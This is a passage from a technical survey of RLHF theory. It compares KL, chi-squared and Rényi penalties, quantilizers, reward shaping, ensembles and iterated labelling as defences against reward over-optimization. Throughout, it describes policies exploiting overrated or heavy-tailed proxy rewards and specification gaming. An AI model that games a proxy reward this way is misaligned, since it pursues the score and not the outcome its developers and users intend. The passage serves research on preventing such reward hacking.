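Even a moderately large R is a problem because of the factor e^(2R), which is 7.4 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor. If one response is much better than another, judges almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about whether it is better by 5 or by 8. Huang and colleagues regard exponential dependence on R as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. The exponent may be improvable, since a 2026 method for problems with finitely many prompts and responses has a bound with e^(R/2)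 instead.

The theorem also assumes that the candidate policies include the target, which is the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. The target changes with β, so this assumption has to hold for the β in use. A large network may come close to the target, but the theorem does not cover approximate matches.

The parameter B also restricts which policies are allowed. If every candidate has implicit reward differences of at most B, its density ratios are at most of order B/β, and many settings of a language model's weights violate this limit. In principle, one could discard all such policies, because the target's implicit reward differences are at most 2R, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking every pair of responses for every policy may be impractical. A KL penalty does not allow similar pruning, since its target may itself have a density ratio near e^(R/β).

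Their alternative, χ²-RLHF, avoids B by training an explicit reward model and then running reinforcement learning with a smoothed penalty,

β·E_π[π/(π_ref + η·π)].

The smoothing parameter η keeps the average in this formula below 1/η, so a few extreme density ratios cannot dominate an estimate from a limited set of prompts. The resulting guarantee depends on C in the same way, with added error terms for the finite set of prompts and imperfect optimization. The method needs no KL term because it does not have to recover rewards from a policy.

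### When the data come from other models

The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, but the reward model's accuracy depends on the distribution of the training data. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy and this distribution are the same. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumption is often false. The widely used UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute.

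They show the effect with three possible responses whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. The data contain the best response 93% of the time, so its reward is easy to estimate. The reference policy gives it only 0.025% of the time and nearly always gives the third response. χPO fails because it treats the best response's reward as uncertain. With the density-ratio cap at their setting of β = 0.001, even a perfect estimate of the 0.5 reward difference would let the mixed-penalty policy give the best response only about 12% of the time.

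The PEPO method splits the preference data into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any of these policies assigns it, after correcting for the policies' different scales. A response that only one policy favours, perhaps because of a misleading subset, stays unlikely. The guarantee depends on how well the data covers the comparison policy, and it does not require knowing the data distribution or C.

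Barla and colleagues also trained larger models on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for following instructions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons and χPO did so in 70.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. In the three-response test, PEPO and χPO both outperformed DPO when the data came from the reference policy.

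This is a fair criticism of how people would use χPO, but PEPO's theory has a larger gap. Its bound grows with the number of prompts and with the square of the number of possible responses, so it is too large to guarantee anything useful for a language model. Barla and colleagues list a guarantee for general policies with an unknown data distribution as an open problem.

A different criticism applies even when the data do come from the reference policy. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, a response's density ratio is proportional to the gap between its score and the threshold λ. If λ lies just below the scores of a large group of good responses, an overrated response with a slightly higher score can have a density ratio several times theirs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* uses this to build cases where the chi-squared policy's shortfall, even with the best β, is larger by any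 chosen factor than that of a policy that samples evenly from the top-scoring reference responses. These cases are consistent with the guarantees for chi-squared penalties, which limit the worst-case shortfall but do not rule out another method doing much better in particular cases.

### Noisy and private labels

Real preference labels contain mistakes, and some reveal private information. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps χPO's φ but replaces the log loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label. Without clipping, the log loss can be arbitrarily large when a confident prediction disagrees with a wrong label. The squared loss is at most 1, so a wrong label can have less effect on training.

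To protect privacy, they flip each label at random with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, this flips 38% of the labels. If preferences are coded as +1 and −1, flipping shrinks their average by a factor

c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is 4.1 at ε = 0.5. The algorithm multiplies the flipped labels by c to correct for this.

If an adversary has also corrupted a fraction α of the labels, the shortfall is at most a constant times

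e^(2R)·(B/R)·√C·(c·√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α)

when the corruption happens before the random flipping. If it happens afterwards, √α becomes √(α·c), because the correction now magnifies the adversary's labels as well. More data reduce the first term but not the term with α. With R = 1, B = 2 and C = 2, the multiplier in front is 21, so the bound exceeds the whole range of rewards once α is above about 0.2%, even if the unstated constant is only 1. Zhou and colleagues believe that α could replace √α in the bound.

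They also tested the method on GPT-2 Large with 1,697 synthetic preferences about financial decisions, using ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1. When corruption came first, SquareχPO beat the starting model 67.0% of the time and χPO beat it 64.2% of the time. When flipping came first, the rates were 60.0% and 59.8%. The test set had only about 170 prompts, so the larger gap between the methods is about five prompts. The drop in both methods' win rates when flipping came first is clearer and agrees with the theory.

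Other researchers have reused the same penalty. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) proves a single-policy guarantee for private labels while keeping the log loss. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) supplements the comparisons with ratings of the responses and proves a similar guarantee for a version that uses the mixed penalty.

### Preferences without a reward

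Under the Bradley-Terry model, preferences cannot be circular, but real people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A general preference model gives each pair of responses its own win probability, and these probabilities need not follow from a single reward function. The usual goal is then a minimax winner, a policy whose worst win rate against any opposing policy is as high as possible.

Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee in this setting. A simple version of their counterexample has four responses. The reference policy gives a and b half the time each, and never gives c or d. Responses a, b and c all tie with one another. There are two possible worlds:

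| | d against a | d against b | d against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | tie | d always wins | d always loses |
| World 2 | d always wins | tie | d always wins |

Always answering a is a minimax winner in world 1, and always answering b is one in world 2. Both policies have a coverage coefficient of only 2. But the data contain only a and b, which tie in both worlds, so a learner cannot tell the worlds apart however much data it has. Every response loses badly to some opponent in one of the two worlds. This could not happen under Bradley-Terry, because two responses that tie have equal rewards and must do equally well against d.

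An iterative version of χPO still has a weaker guarantee. It first uses the preference data to estimate how likely one response is to beat another. In each round, it rewards responses for beating a sample from the current policy, and updates the policy with one penalty for moving away from the reference policy and another for moving too far in a single round. The final policy is an average of the policies from all rounds.

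For any coverage level C, the error is at most the sum of two parts. The first grows in proportion to C and shrinks with more data. The second is how much better the strongest possible opponent does against the tuned policy than the strongest opponent whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is at most C. The guarantee is therefore useful when the data cover a nearly best reply to any policy, even if they cover many other policies badly. In the four-response example, d is the best reply to a or b in one of the worlds but never appears in the data, so the second part stays large for every C.

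## Which divergence penalties control which tails

The guarantee for χPO assumes bounded rewards, but limiting the chi-squared divergence also limits how far the average of an unbounded reward can move, if the reward has finite variance under the reference policy. Heavier tails require Rényi divergences of higher order. The strictest of these caps the density ratio and works for any reward with a finite mean. The stronger divergences also limit how often the policy can give good responses that are rare under the reference policy, and they can become extremely large over a long text.

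### Matching moments to divergences

Let h be any function of the response, such as the proxy reward U or the error X, and let w be the density ratio. For α > 1, write k = α/(α − 1). Hölder's inequality gives

E_π[|h|] = E_ref[w·|h|] ≤ (E_ref[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_ref[|h|^k])^(1/k).

The first factor equals exp(D_α/k), where D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α. Bounding D_α therefore bounds the average of any h whose k-th moment under the reference policy is finite. Replacing w and h with w − 1 and h − E_ref[h] bounds the change in the average, and this bound shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

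It is also necessary that the k-th moment of h be finite. If it is infinite, some policy has a finite D_α and an infinite average of |h|. Mixing a small enough share of that policy into the reference policy keeps the divergence within any budget, but the average stays infinite.

A power law P(U > t) = t^(−a) has a finite k-th moment only if k is below a, which means that α must exceed a/(a − 1):

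| Upper tail of the reward | KL budget | Rényi budget | Density-ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal or exponential | works | any α > 1 works | works |
| lognormal, or Weibull with θ < 1 | fails | any α > 1 works | works |
| t^(−3) | fails | needs α > 1.5, so χ² works | works |
| t^(−1.5) | fails | needs α > 3, so χ² fails | works |
| t^(−1) or heavier | fails | fails | fails, as the mean is already infinite |

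KL is the limit as α tends to 1 and k tends to infinity, but it can fail to control a reward whose moments are all finite. KL control requires the average of e^(λU) to be finite for some λ > 0, which is not true of lognormal rewards. A penalty of any order α above 1 does control lognormal rewards, though only weakly when α is close to 1. For a Weibull reward with P(U > t) = exp(−√t), which has a mean of 2, the factor (E[U^k])^(1/k) in Hölder's inequality is 4.9 at α = 2 and 82 at α = 1.1.

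### The variance bound

At α = 2 the rule becomes

|E_π[U] − E_ref[U]| ≤ √(Var_ref(U)·χ²).

The same bound holds for V, so a chi-squared budget limits the fall in true reward even when V has a heavy lower tail, as long as V has finite variance. Huang and colleagues use the same inequality to extend a reward model's accuracy to a tuned policy, so their argument also requires the reward model's errors to have finite variance.

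The bound is exact when the density ratio is a linear function of the proxy reward:

w = 1 + (U − E_ref[U])·√(χ²/Var_ref(U)).

This is the best policy for U under a chi-squared limit small enough that w never becomes negative. True reward changes by ρσ_V·√χ², where ρ is the correlation between U and V under the reference policy and σ_V is the standard deviation of V. True reward therefore rises whenever the correlation is positive, as Laidlaw and colleagues require of a reasonable proxy.

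In the three-response example from the first section, w stays non-negative up to χ² = 1.97. At that point the policy answers B 91% of the time and C 9% of the time, for a true reward of 0.72, compared with only about 0.40 for the best KL-penalized policy. Increasing the budget beyond χ² = 1.97 moves probability from B to C, and true reward falls.

### Pricing the Pareto construction

The policies that defeat every KL budget give rewards above t a total probability of 10/t. If q is the reference probability of exceeding t, their chi-squared divergence is about (10/t)²/q:

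| t | Tuned probability of exceeding t | χ² with tail t^(−3) | χ² with tail t^(−1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 million | 0.32 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 billion | 0.03 |

With the t^(−3) tail, more extreme exploits incur a larger chi-squared penalty, so the policy can't use them to gain reward with little penalty. At t = 100,000, the tuned policy makes an exploiting response 10¹¹ times as likely as the reference policy does, and the response earns 150,000 on average. A KL penalty subtracts about 25β from that reward, while a chi-squared penalty subtracts about 10¹¹·β.

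This reward has a variance of 0.75, so by the variance bound, raising its average by 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The smallest divergence that actually achieves this is 665. The policy with that divergence gives only responses that score above 5.5, which make up 0.6% of the reference policy's responses. Anyone who read a few of its answers would therefore probably notice the change, unlike with the KL exploit at t = 100,000.

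With the t^(−1.5) tail, the reward has infinite variance, and the chi-squared divergence of the constructed policies goes to zero as t grows. These policies still raise the average reward by about 30 at every t in the table, so a limit on chi-squared divergence fails here, just as a limit on KL does. A limit on the Rényi divergence of order 4 would stop them, because the average of w⁴ grows like √t.

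### What risk analysts already knew

Researchers who study model risk in finance and insurance had already compared KL with other divergences. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) gives formulas for the worst expected loss under KL and other f-divergences. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) extends the duality behind the Donsker-Varadhan inequality to Rényi divergences. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) applies such bounds to quantities with no finite exponential moment.

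Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, studied how heavy a tail can become within a given divergence budget. If the reference tail falls like x^(−a), the worst-case tail under a Rényi budget of order α falls like x^(−a/k), with the same k as above, whatever the size of the budget. The mean stays finite when a exceeds k, which agrees with Hölder's inequality. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) shows that, for polynomial divergences, even a small ball contains distributions with exponents arbitrarily close to the worst-case exponent.

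Blanchet and Murthy find that, within a KL budget, the worst-case tail probability falls only logarithmically when the reference distribution is a power law. For an exponential reference, it falls like 1/x. The 1/x curve uses the worst distribution at each x separately. No single distribution within the budget can have a 1/x tail, because its mean would be infinite, and the Donsker-Varadhan inequality implies that every distribution within the budget has a finite mean.

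*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) derives the worst-case tail for several divergences. Under chi-squared, the worst-case tail of a power law has half the original exponent. The Jeffreys divergence, which adds the two directions of KL, controls the tail no better than KL does. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that is always finite, controls it less well than KL. With the paper's scaling, a Jensen-Shannon budget of 0.1 lets a distribution put 14% of its probability above any threshold, however high.

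Another test of the method used 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims. A power law fitted to the top 5% had an exponent of 2.03, just above the value of 2 that the chi-squared divergence requires. But the 95% confidence interval reached down to about 1.32, where chi-squared would fail. Choosing α for a reward model would involve the same uncertainty, and would also require extrapolating to responses far too rare to sample.

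Kruse and colleagues consider polynomial divergences, a family equivalent to Rényi's, too restrictive for lognormal models. The heaviest tails allowed by a polynomial divergence budget are lognormal with a slightly larger variance parameter, so a risk analysis using one ignores power laws that may be plausible. They therefore designed divergences between KL and the polynomial family. The same restrictiveness is useful in tuning a language model, because the penalty is meant to exclude policies with much heavier reward tails.

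### Rényi budgets for language models

Zhang and colleagues brought Rényi budgets to RLHF. They show that the policy with the highest average reward under a budget of order α has density ratio

w ∝ max(0, U − λ)^(1/(α−1)),

where the threshold λ depends on the budget. The result requires a finite k-th moment. (If the budget is large enough, the best policy gives only responses with the maximum reward.) Blanchet and Murthy had stated a solution of the same form for worst-case losses. At α = 2 it is the chi-squared solution from the previous section.

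Suppose one response scores 1 above the threshold and another scores 100 above it. The policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor w. The second response's w is 10,000 times the first's at α = 1.5, 100 times at α = 2 and 10 times at α = 3. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it is about 10⁴³ times the first's. At a fixed α, w grows like a power of the reward rather than exponentially, which limits the influence of extreme rewards. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with this effect, but the truncation removes low-scoring responses.

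Their Theorem 5.2 covers the family of rewards with tail exponent θ from the first section. For any policy,

E_π[U] − E_ref[U] ≤ C·(2^(1/θ)·(D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C measures the scale of the reward and c depends on α and θ. For large budgets this improves greatly on Hölder's inequality. With θ = 1/2 the limit grows like the square of the divergence, whereas the variance bound grows like e^(D₂/2).

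The theorem gives only a loose limit when the budget is small. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the constant c is at least 1.31, so the limit never drops below 8.9 times C, even for a policy identical to the reference. The variance bound, by contrast, shrinks to zero as the budget does.

The theorem also leaves out power-law rewards. The choice of order matters most for these, since any α above 1 controls the rewards that the theorem does cover. Hölder's inequality covers the power-law case.

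For best-of-n sampling, Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 gives

D_α ≤ (1/(α − 1))·log[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)].

The Rényi divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is at most log n for every order α, so choosing n ≤ e^ε keeps the divergence within ε. For n = 16, the divergence of order 2 is at most 2.1 nats, slightly more than the KL divergence of 1.8 nats.

### A Rényi penalty is weaker than a Rényi budget

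Theorem 5.2 applies to a budget on the divergence, but Zhang and colleagues' training runs instead subtract a penalty, β·D_α, from the reward. With a heavy-tailed reward, this penalized objective has no maximum, whatever the values of α and β.

Let q be the reference policy's probability of giving a response that scores above t. A policy that gives only those responses, and keeps their relative probabilities, has a density ratio of 1/q on them and zero elsewhere, so its Rényi divergence is log(1/q) at every order. With the t^(−3) tail, t = 1,000 gives an average reward of 1,500 at a divergence of 21 nats, and t = 1,000,000 gives an average reward of 1.5 million at only 41 nats. The reward outgrows any fixed multiple of the divergence. The same is true of any heavy tail, because by definition log(1/q) grows more slowly than t.

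The logarithm in the Rényi divergence causes the problem, so penalizing χ² itself avoids it. By the variance bound, the gain minus the penalty is at most √(Var·χ²) − β·χ², which never exceeds Var/(4β). A developer who prefers a Rényi penalty could penalize the average of w^α directly, or bound the rewards, in which case the objective has a maximum again.

### Density-ratio caps and quantilizers

As α tends to infinity, k tends to 1 and the budget becomes a cap M on the density ratio. For any cost c that is never negative,

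E_π[c] = E_ref[w·c] ≤ M·E_ref[c].

The only assumption needed about the tail of c is that c has a finite mean. For example, with the t^(−1.5) tail, giving only the top 1% of responses raises the average reward from 3 to 65, the highest average any policy with M = 100 can reach.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a design for safer AI systems on this inequality. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions that people would take, instead of taking the action with the highest expected utility. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100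 times.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of a proxy. If the proxy never underrates an action, so that X ≥ 0, the quantilizer's true reward is at least

E_π[U] − E_ref[X]/q.

Taylor proved that no strategy with the same largest density ratio as a quantilizer has a better guarantee. An adversary who knows the strategy can put all the hidden cost on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor, so keeping the other ratios lower adds no safety. The best strategy therefore raises the probabilities of all the top-scoring actions by the largest factor allowed, as a quantilizer does.

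The quantilizer's guarantee fails if the error X can be arbitrarily large in both directions and we know only its average. Large hidden benefits may then offset large hidden costs under the trusted distribution, and the quantilizer may keep the costs while dropping the benefits. Carey proves that only exact imitation of the trusted distribution is safe in this case. Limiting the error's average size, E_ref[|X|], would restore protection because |X| is a non-negative cost.

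Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards, using human play as the trusted distribution. The quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the proxy on all three. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The guarantee limits hidden costs but doesn't promise an improvement over imitation, so the pinball result is consistent with it. The quantilizers also only approximated the ideal one, because they learned from a limited number of recorded games.

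### Rare good responses

χPO's drawback of holding back rare good responses gets worse at higher orders. Suppose the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model correctly recognizes solutions. With a budget of 2.3 nats, a KL constraint lets the success rate rise to 43%. The same budget at order 2, which means χ² = 9, allows 9.6%, and at infinite order, where M = 10, it allows only 1%.

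If the rare responses are harmful ones that the reward model overrates, the same percentages measure the protection against them. Relaxing the budget lets a developer gain more from good responses, but it loosens the limit on bad ones equally. A better trade-off requires information about the rewards themselves, such as the uncertainty margins in Zhao and colleagues' method.

### Long texts

A response consists of many tokens. KL adds up over them, but 1 + χ² multiplies. If each token has a chi-squared divergence of 0.05 given any preceding text, then 500 tokens have

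1 + χ² = 1.05⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰.

Suppose every token is an independent choice between two words, and tuning modestly raises the probability of one from 50% to 61%. The chi-squared divergence is then about 0.05 per token, but the KL divergence is only about 0.025 nats per token, or 12.6 nats for a text of about 500 tokens.

For a light-tailed reward, the KL bound is then far more useful. If the reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, the KL bound limits the change in average reward to 5, while the variance bound allows about 200,000. Keeping the chi-squared divergence of the whole text at 1 would let tuning raise each word's probability only from 50% to 51.9%. A whole-text chi-squared penalty therefore discourages even harmless small changes of style spread over many tokens. Density-ratio caps also multiply, so a cap of 10 on each of ten successive decisions allows a ratio of 10¹⁰ for the whole sequence.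 This is one reason to expect quantilizers to do poorly in repeated decisions, and MIRI reports that they behave poorly in repeated games.

Chi-squared divergence is severe on long texts because it multiplies across tokens. An obvious remedy is to compute it at each token and add up the results, as KL does. This keeps the penalty small, but it also removes the multiplication that protects against heavy tails, so the policy can again reach extreme rewards with little penalty. Take the exploit at t = 100,000, with reference probability 10⁻¹⁵ and tuned probability 10⁻⁴, and suppose that it consists of 15 tokens to which the reference policy gives probability 0.1 each. Over the whole text, the chi-squared divergence is 10 million. Summed token by token and averaged over the tuned policy's own responses, it is only about 0.01, because the policy produces the exploit so rarely.

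## The case for correcting the reward instead of the penalty

Penalties on density ratios cannot distinguish rare good responses from overrated ones. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose changing the reward itself. They argue that training with a KL penalty still maximizes the wrong objective, only within a smaller region around the reference policy. The penalty limits the damage without repairing the proxy, so they call it a "last-resort hedge". The same argument applies to chi-squared and Rényi penalties.

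The three-response example from the first section supports correcting the reward. The proxy overrates response C by 6, and no strength of KL penalty raises the true reward above about 0.40. If C's score were corrected to its true value of −2, a policy trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.25 would give the good response B 97% of the time. But developers do not know which scores are wrong, so a practical correction has to rely on something else, such as uncertainty estimates or new human labels.

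### Guarding against regret

Wang and colleagues begin with a set of plausible rewards, which for each prompt differ from the learned scores by at most δ in total across all possible responses. This set comes from a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution over reward functions within a given average distance of the learned one. A policy's expected reward depends only on each response's average reward, so the ball reduces to the limit of δ on the total difference.

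They judge a policy by its regret, which is how much more the best policy for the altered scores would earn. The most damaging change adds all of δ to one response k. The best policy then always answers k and earns U_k + δ, while π earns E_π[U] + δ·π_k, where π_k is the probability that π answers k. The regret is therefore

U_k − E_π[U] + δ·(1 − π_k).

It is largest for the response with the highest U_k − δ·π_k, meaning one with a high score that the policy seldom gives.

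The policy with the smallest worst-case regret assigns each response except the top-scoring one probability (U_i − t)/δ if its score U_i exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top-scoring response gets the remaining probability. When δ is small, the policy always outputs the top-scoring response. As δ grows, t falls and the policy spreads out, approaching a uniform choice among all possible responses. For a language model, nearly all possible responses are gibberish, and the formula contains no reference policy to rule them out.

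In the three-response example, δ = 6 is just large enough to cover the real error. The regret-minimizing policy then chooses C 83% of the time and B 17%, for a true reward of −1.5. Ordinary robust optimization, which maximizes the worst-case reward, would choose the three responses equally often and get −0.33. Wang and colleagues prove that their method does at least as well as ordinary robust optimization when the proxy ranks responses correctly and only the sizes of its scores are wrong, but that proof doesn't apply here because the proxy ranks the worst response first.

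Training cannot list every response, so their algorithm replaces the maximum over responses with a smooth version, which adds a bonus to each score:

δ·exp((U_i − δ·π_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((U_j − δ·π_j)/τ).

The temperature τ sets how sharply the bonus favours the response with the largest U_i − δ·π_i. The algorithm estimates the bonus from a small group of sampled responses, but the exact formula with δ = 6 and τ = 2 gives C 91% of the total bonus at the reference policy, because C has a high score and a low probability. The correction would therefore at first speed up the move towards C, the overrated response, and would favour the other responses only once C had become common.

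Wang and colleagues also let δ grow with the policy's KL divergence from the reference. Their justification uses the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, so it covers only light-tailed errors.

The experiments tuned a model with half a billion parameters and measured the gain on a separate, larger reward model. With the correction, the best checkpoint gained 1.43 on average over five runs, a modest improvement over GRPO's 1.27. PPO gained 1.20 and ordinary robust optimization gained 0.79. No run subtracted a KL penalty, so the results do not show whether the correction beats a well-tuned penalty. The experiments also used the larger reward model to help choose δ and other settings, which a developer without a trusted measure of quality could not do.

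### Rewards adjusted for uncertainty

Another correction treats the reward of each response as a probability distribution. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) ask which single score the KL-penalized objective should then use.

Averaging the optimal policy's usual weight, exp(r/β), over the uncertainty about the reward r is equivalent to using the score

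β·log E[exp(r/β)].

Because the exponential is convex, this score is never below the mean reward, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. The pessimistic alternative imagines an adversary who may replace the distribution of r with a worse one, at a cost of β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The worst case is

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

which is never above the mean. If r is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the two scores are μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β).

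Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often. The first is certainly worth 1, and the second is worth 0 or 2 with equal chance, so both have a mean of 1. The table shows the score of the uncertain response and, in brackets, how often the tuned policy gives it:

| β | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 (53%) | 0.76 (47%) | 0.75 |
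| 0.5 | 1.66 (79%) | 0.34 (21%) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.83 (96%) | 0.17 (4%) | −1 |

Someone who only wants the highest expected reward should use neither formula, since both responses have a mean of 1. The optimistic score differs from the mean because it averages exp(r/β), which Hahami and colleagues interpret as the probability that a response is optimal. Pessimism makes sense when the estimated means are unreliable, because optimization selects responses whose estimated means are too high.

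The pessimistic formula includes three existing rules for combining reward models. It approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks, and for normal distributions it subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. In the last column, the variance rule scores the uncertain response at −1 when β = 0.25, although that response cannot be worth less than 0.

The formula also uses β to set both the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy and the degree of pessimism. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that these need not be equal. They calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a typical error of 71%. If the uncertainty about a response has a heavy lower tail, the response's pessimistic score is minus infinity, and they suggest using quantiles instead. Zhao and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm follows the same idea.

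### Bounded and reshaped rewards

Bounding the reward removes its heavy tail, which prevents unlimited proxy reward and requires no estimate of uncertainty. Kwa and colleagues agree that this prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they object that it can misrepresent the goal. For example, a trading agent's profits are heavy-tailed. If training clips them, the agent gets the same reward however far a gain or loss exceeds the limit, so it has no incentive to account for the difference.

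Suppose one trading strategy earns 1 every day, while another earns 2 on most days but loses 10,000 on one day in a thousand. The second loses 8 a day on average. Clipping each day's result to between −5 and 5 makes the second appear to earn 1.99 a day, so it looks better than the first. Clipping does less harm when the score is not the real goal, as in Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. Ratings of chat responses seem closer to the Atari case than to trading.

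*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proxy reward with σ(U − U_ref), where U is the reward model's score for the new response and U_ref is its score for a response from the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability the reward model assigns to the new response being preferred. The method, called Preference as Reward (PAR), usually averages over ten reference responses. The shaped reward rises fastest near the reference policy's typical score and then levels off.

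PAR keeps the scores in the same order when it uses the same reference responses for all of them. In the three-response example, averaging over the whole reference policy turns the scores 0, 1 and 4 into 0.41, 0.63 and 0.97. C keeps the highest score, but its lead over B shrinks relative to B's lead over A. With the best β, true reward rises from about 0.40 to 0.47.

In Fu and colleagues' main experiment, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO and had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model. These are the win rates after one pass through the data, adjusted for length:

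| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.1% |
| clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| from a reward model with the averaged weights of five | 60.7% |
| rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling on the reward helped in a separate test. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped, lowering the proxy reward and improving the win rate. The comparison in the table used a coefficient of only 0.005, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap between PAR and the unchanged reward.

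At that coefficient, a reward between 0 and 1 still allows density ratios up to e²⁰⁰, so the benefit of PAR is very unlikely to come from the optimum of the penalized objective. Fu and colleagues attribute much of it to steadier training, because very large rewards make it hard for PPO to learn to predict future reward. PAR helped less with GRPO, which doesn't use such predictions. PAR also barely improved the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage was that performance stayed high for longer, which makes it easier to stop training at a good time.

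### Several reward models

Averaging several reward models cancels only the errors that they do not share. Suppose each of J models has error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ²·[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J].

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four real models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

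They also prove that we cannot detect a shared error from the models' scores alone. If we lower a response's true quality by some amount and raise every model's error by the same amount, all the scores stay the same. In the three-response example, if every model overrates C by 6, they all agree about C, so a penalty for disagreement subtracts nothing from its score.

Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models on choosing the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Averaging the five models' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model, and it also reduced how much the chosen answers' scores overstated their quality. None of the other rules they tried, including the minimum and a penalty for disagreement, reliably beat the plain average. The test used only 120 problems and a weak model that rarely solved them, so small differences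 between the rules could have gone unnoticed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, both ensemble methods did worse than ordinary PPO.

A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one to predict a range for each reward and use held-out data to adjust the range until it contains the true reward about 90% of the time. Responses with wide ranges then have less influence during GRPO training.

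Four responses to a request for a brief tip illustrate the problem. A long answer full of buzzwords scores 20, while a useful one scores 8. The group average is 9, so GRPO would discourage the useful answer. The proposed model explained 79% of the variation in scores on the half of the UltraFeedback test data it was most certain about, compared with 63% for an ensemble of separately trained models. The reported results cover only reward prediction, so they don't show how much the method improves a tuned policy.

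### Fresh labels during training

New comparisons can reveal errors that all existing reward models share. They also improve coverage, because the responses now come from the tuned policy. In the three-response example, only 2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy include C, but 44% of pairs drawn from the policy tuned with β = 1 do, so judges can repeatedly see that C is worse than B.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of this process with small language models. In each round they had a gold model with 7 billion parameters label comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, then trained a new reward model and tuned the policy again.

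In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. Most of the gains came within three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Real labellers would be noisier than the gold model and have their own blind spots.

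Fresh labels also help only with responses that the policy produces. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) notes that a policy relying on its own randomness may never try a good response to which it assigns low probability. Some earlier methods train the reward model to be optimistic, by favouring rewards under which the best penalized policy would do well. Li and colleagues prove that this optimism does not change the resulting policies under a KL penalty, and that it pulls them back towards the reference under many other divergences. They propose a bonus that is larger for responses the reference policy rarely gives.

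Optimism about uncertain rewards makes sense when people are about to check the responses, because trying an uncertain one can provide useful training data for the reward model. Pessimism is safer for the policy that users will interact with.

### Far from the data

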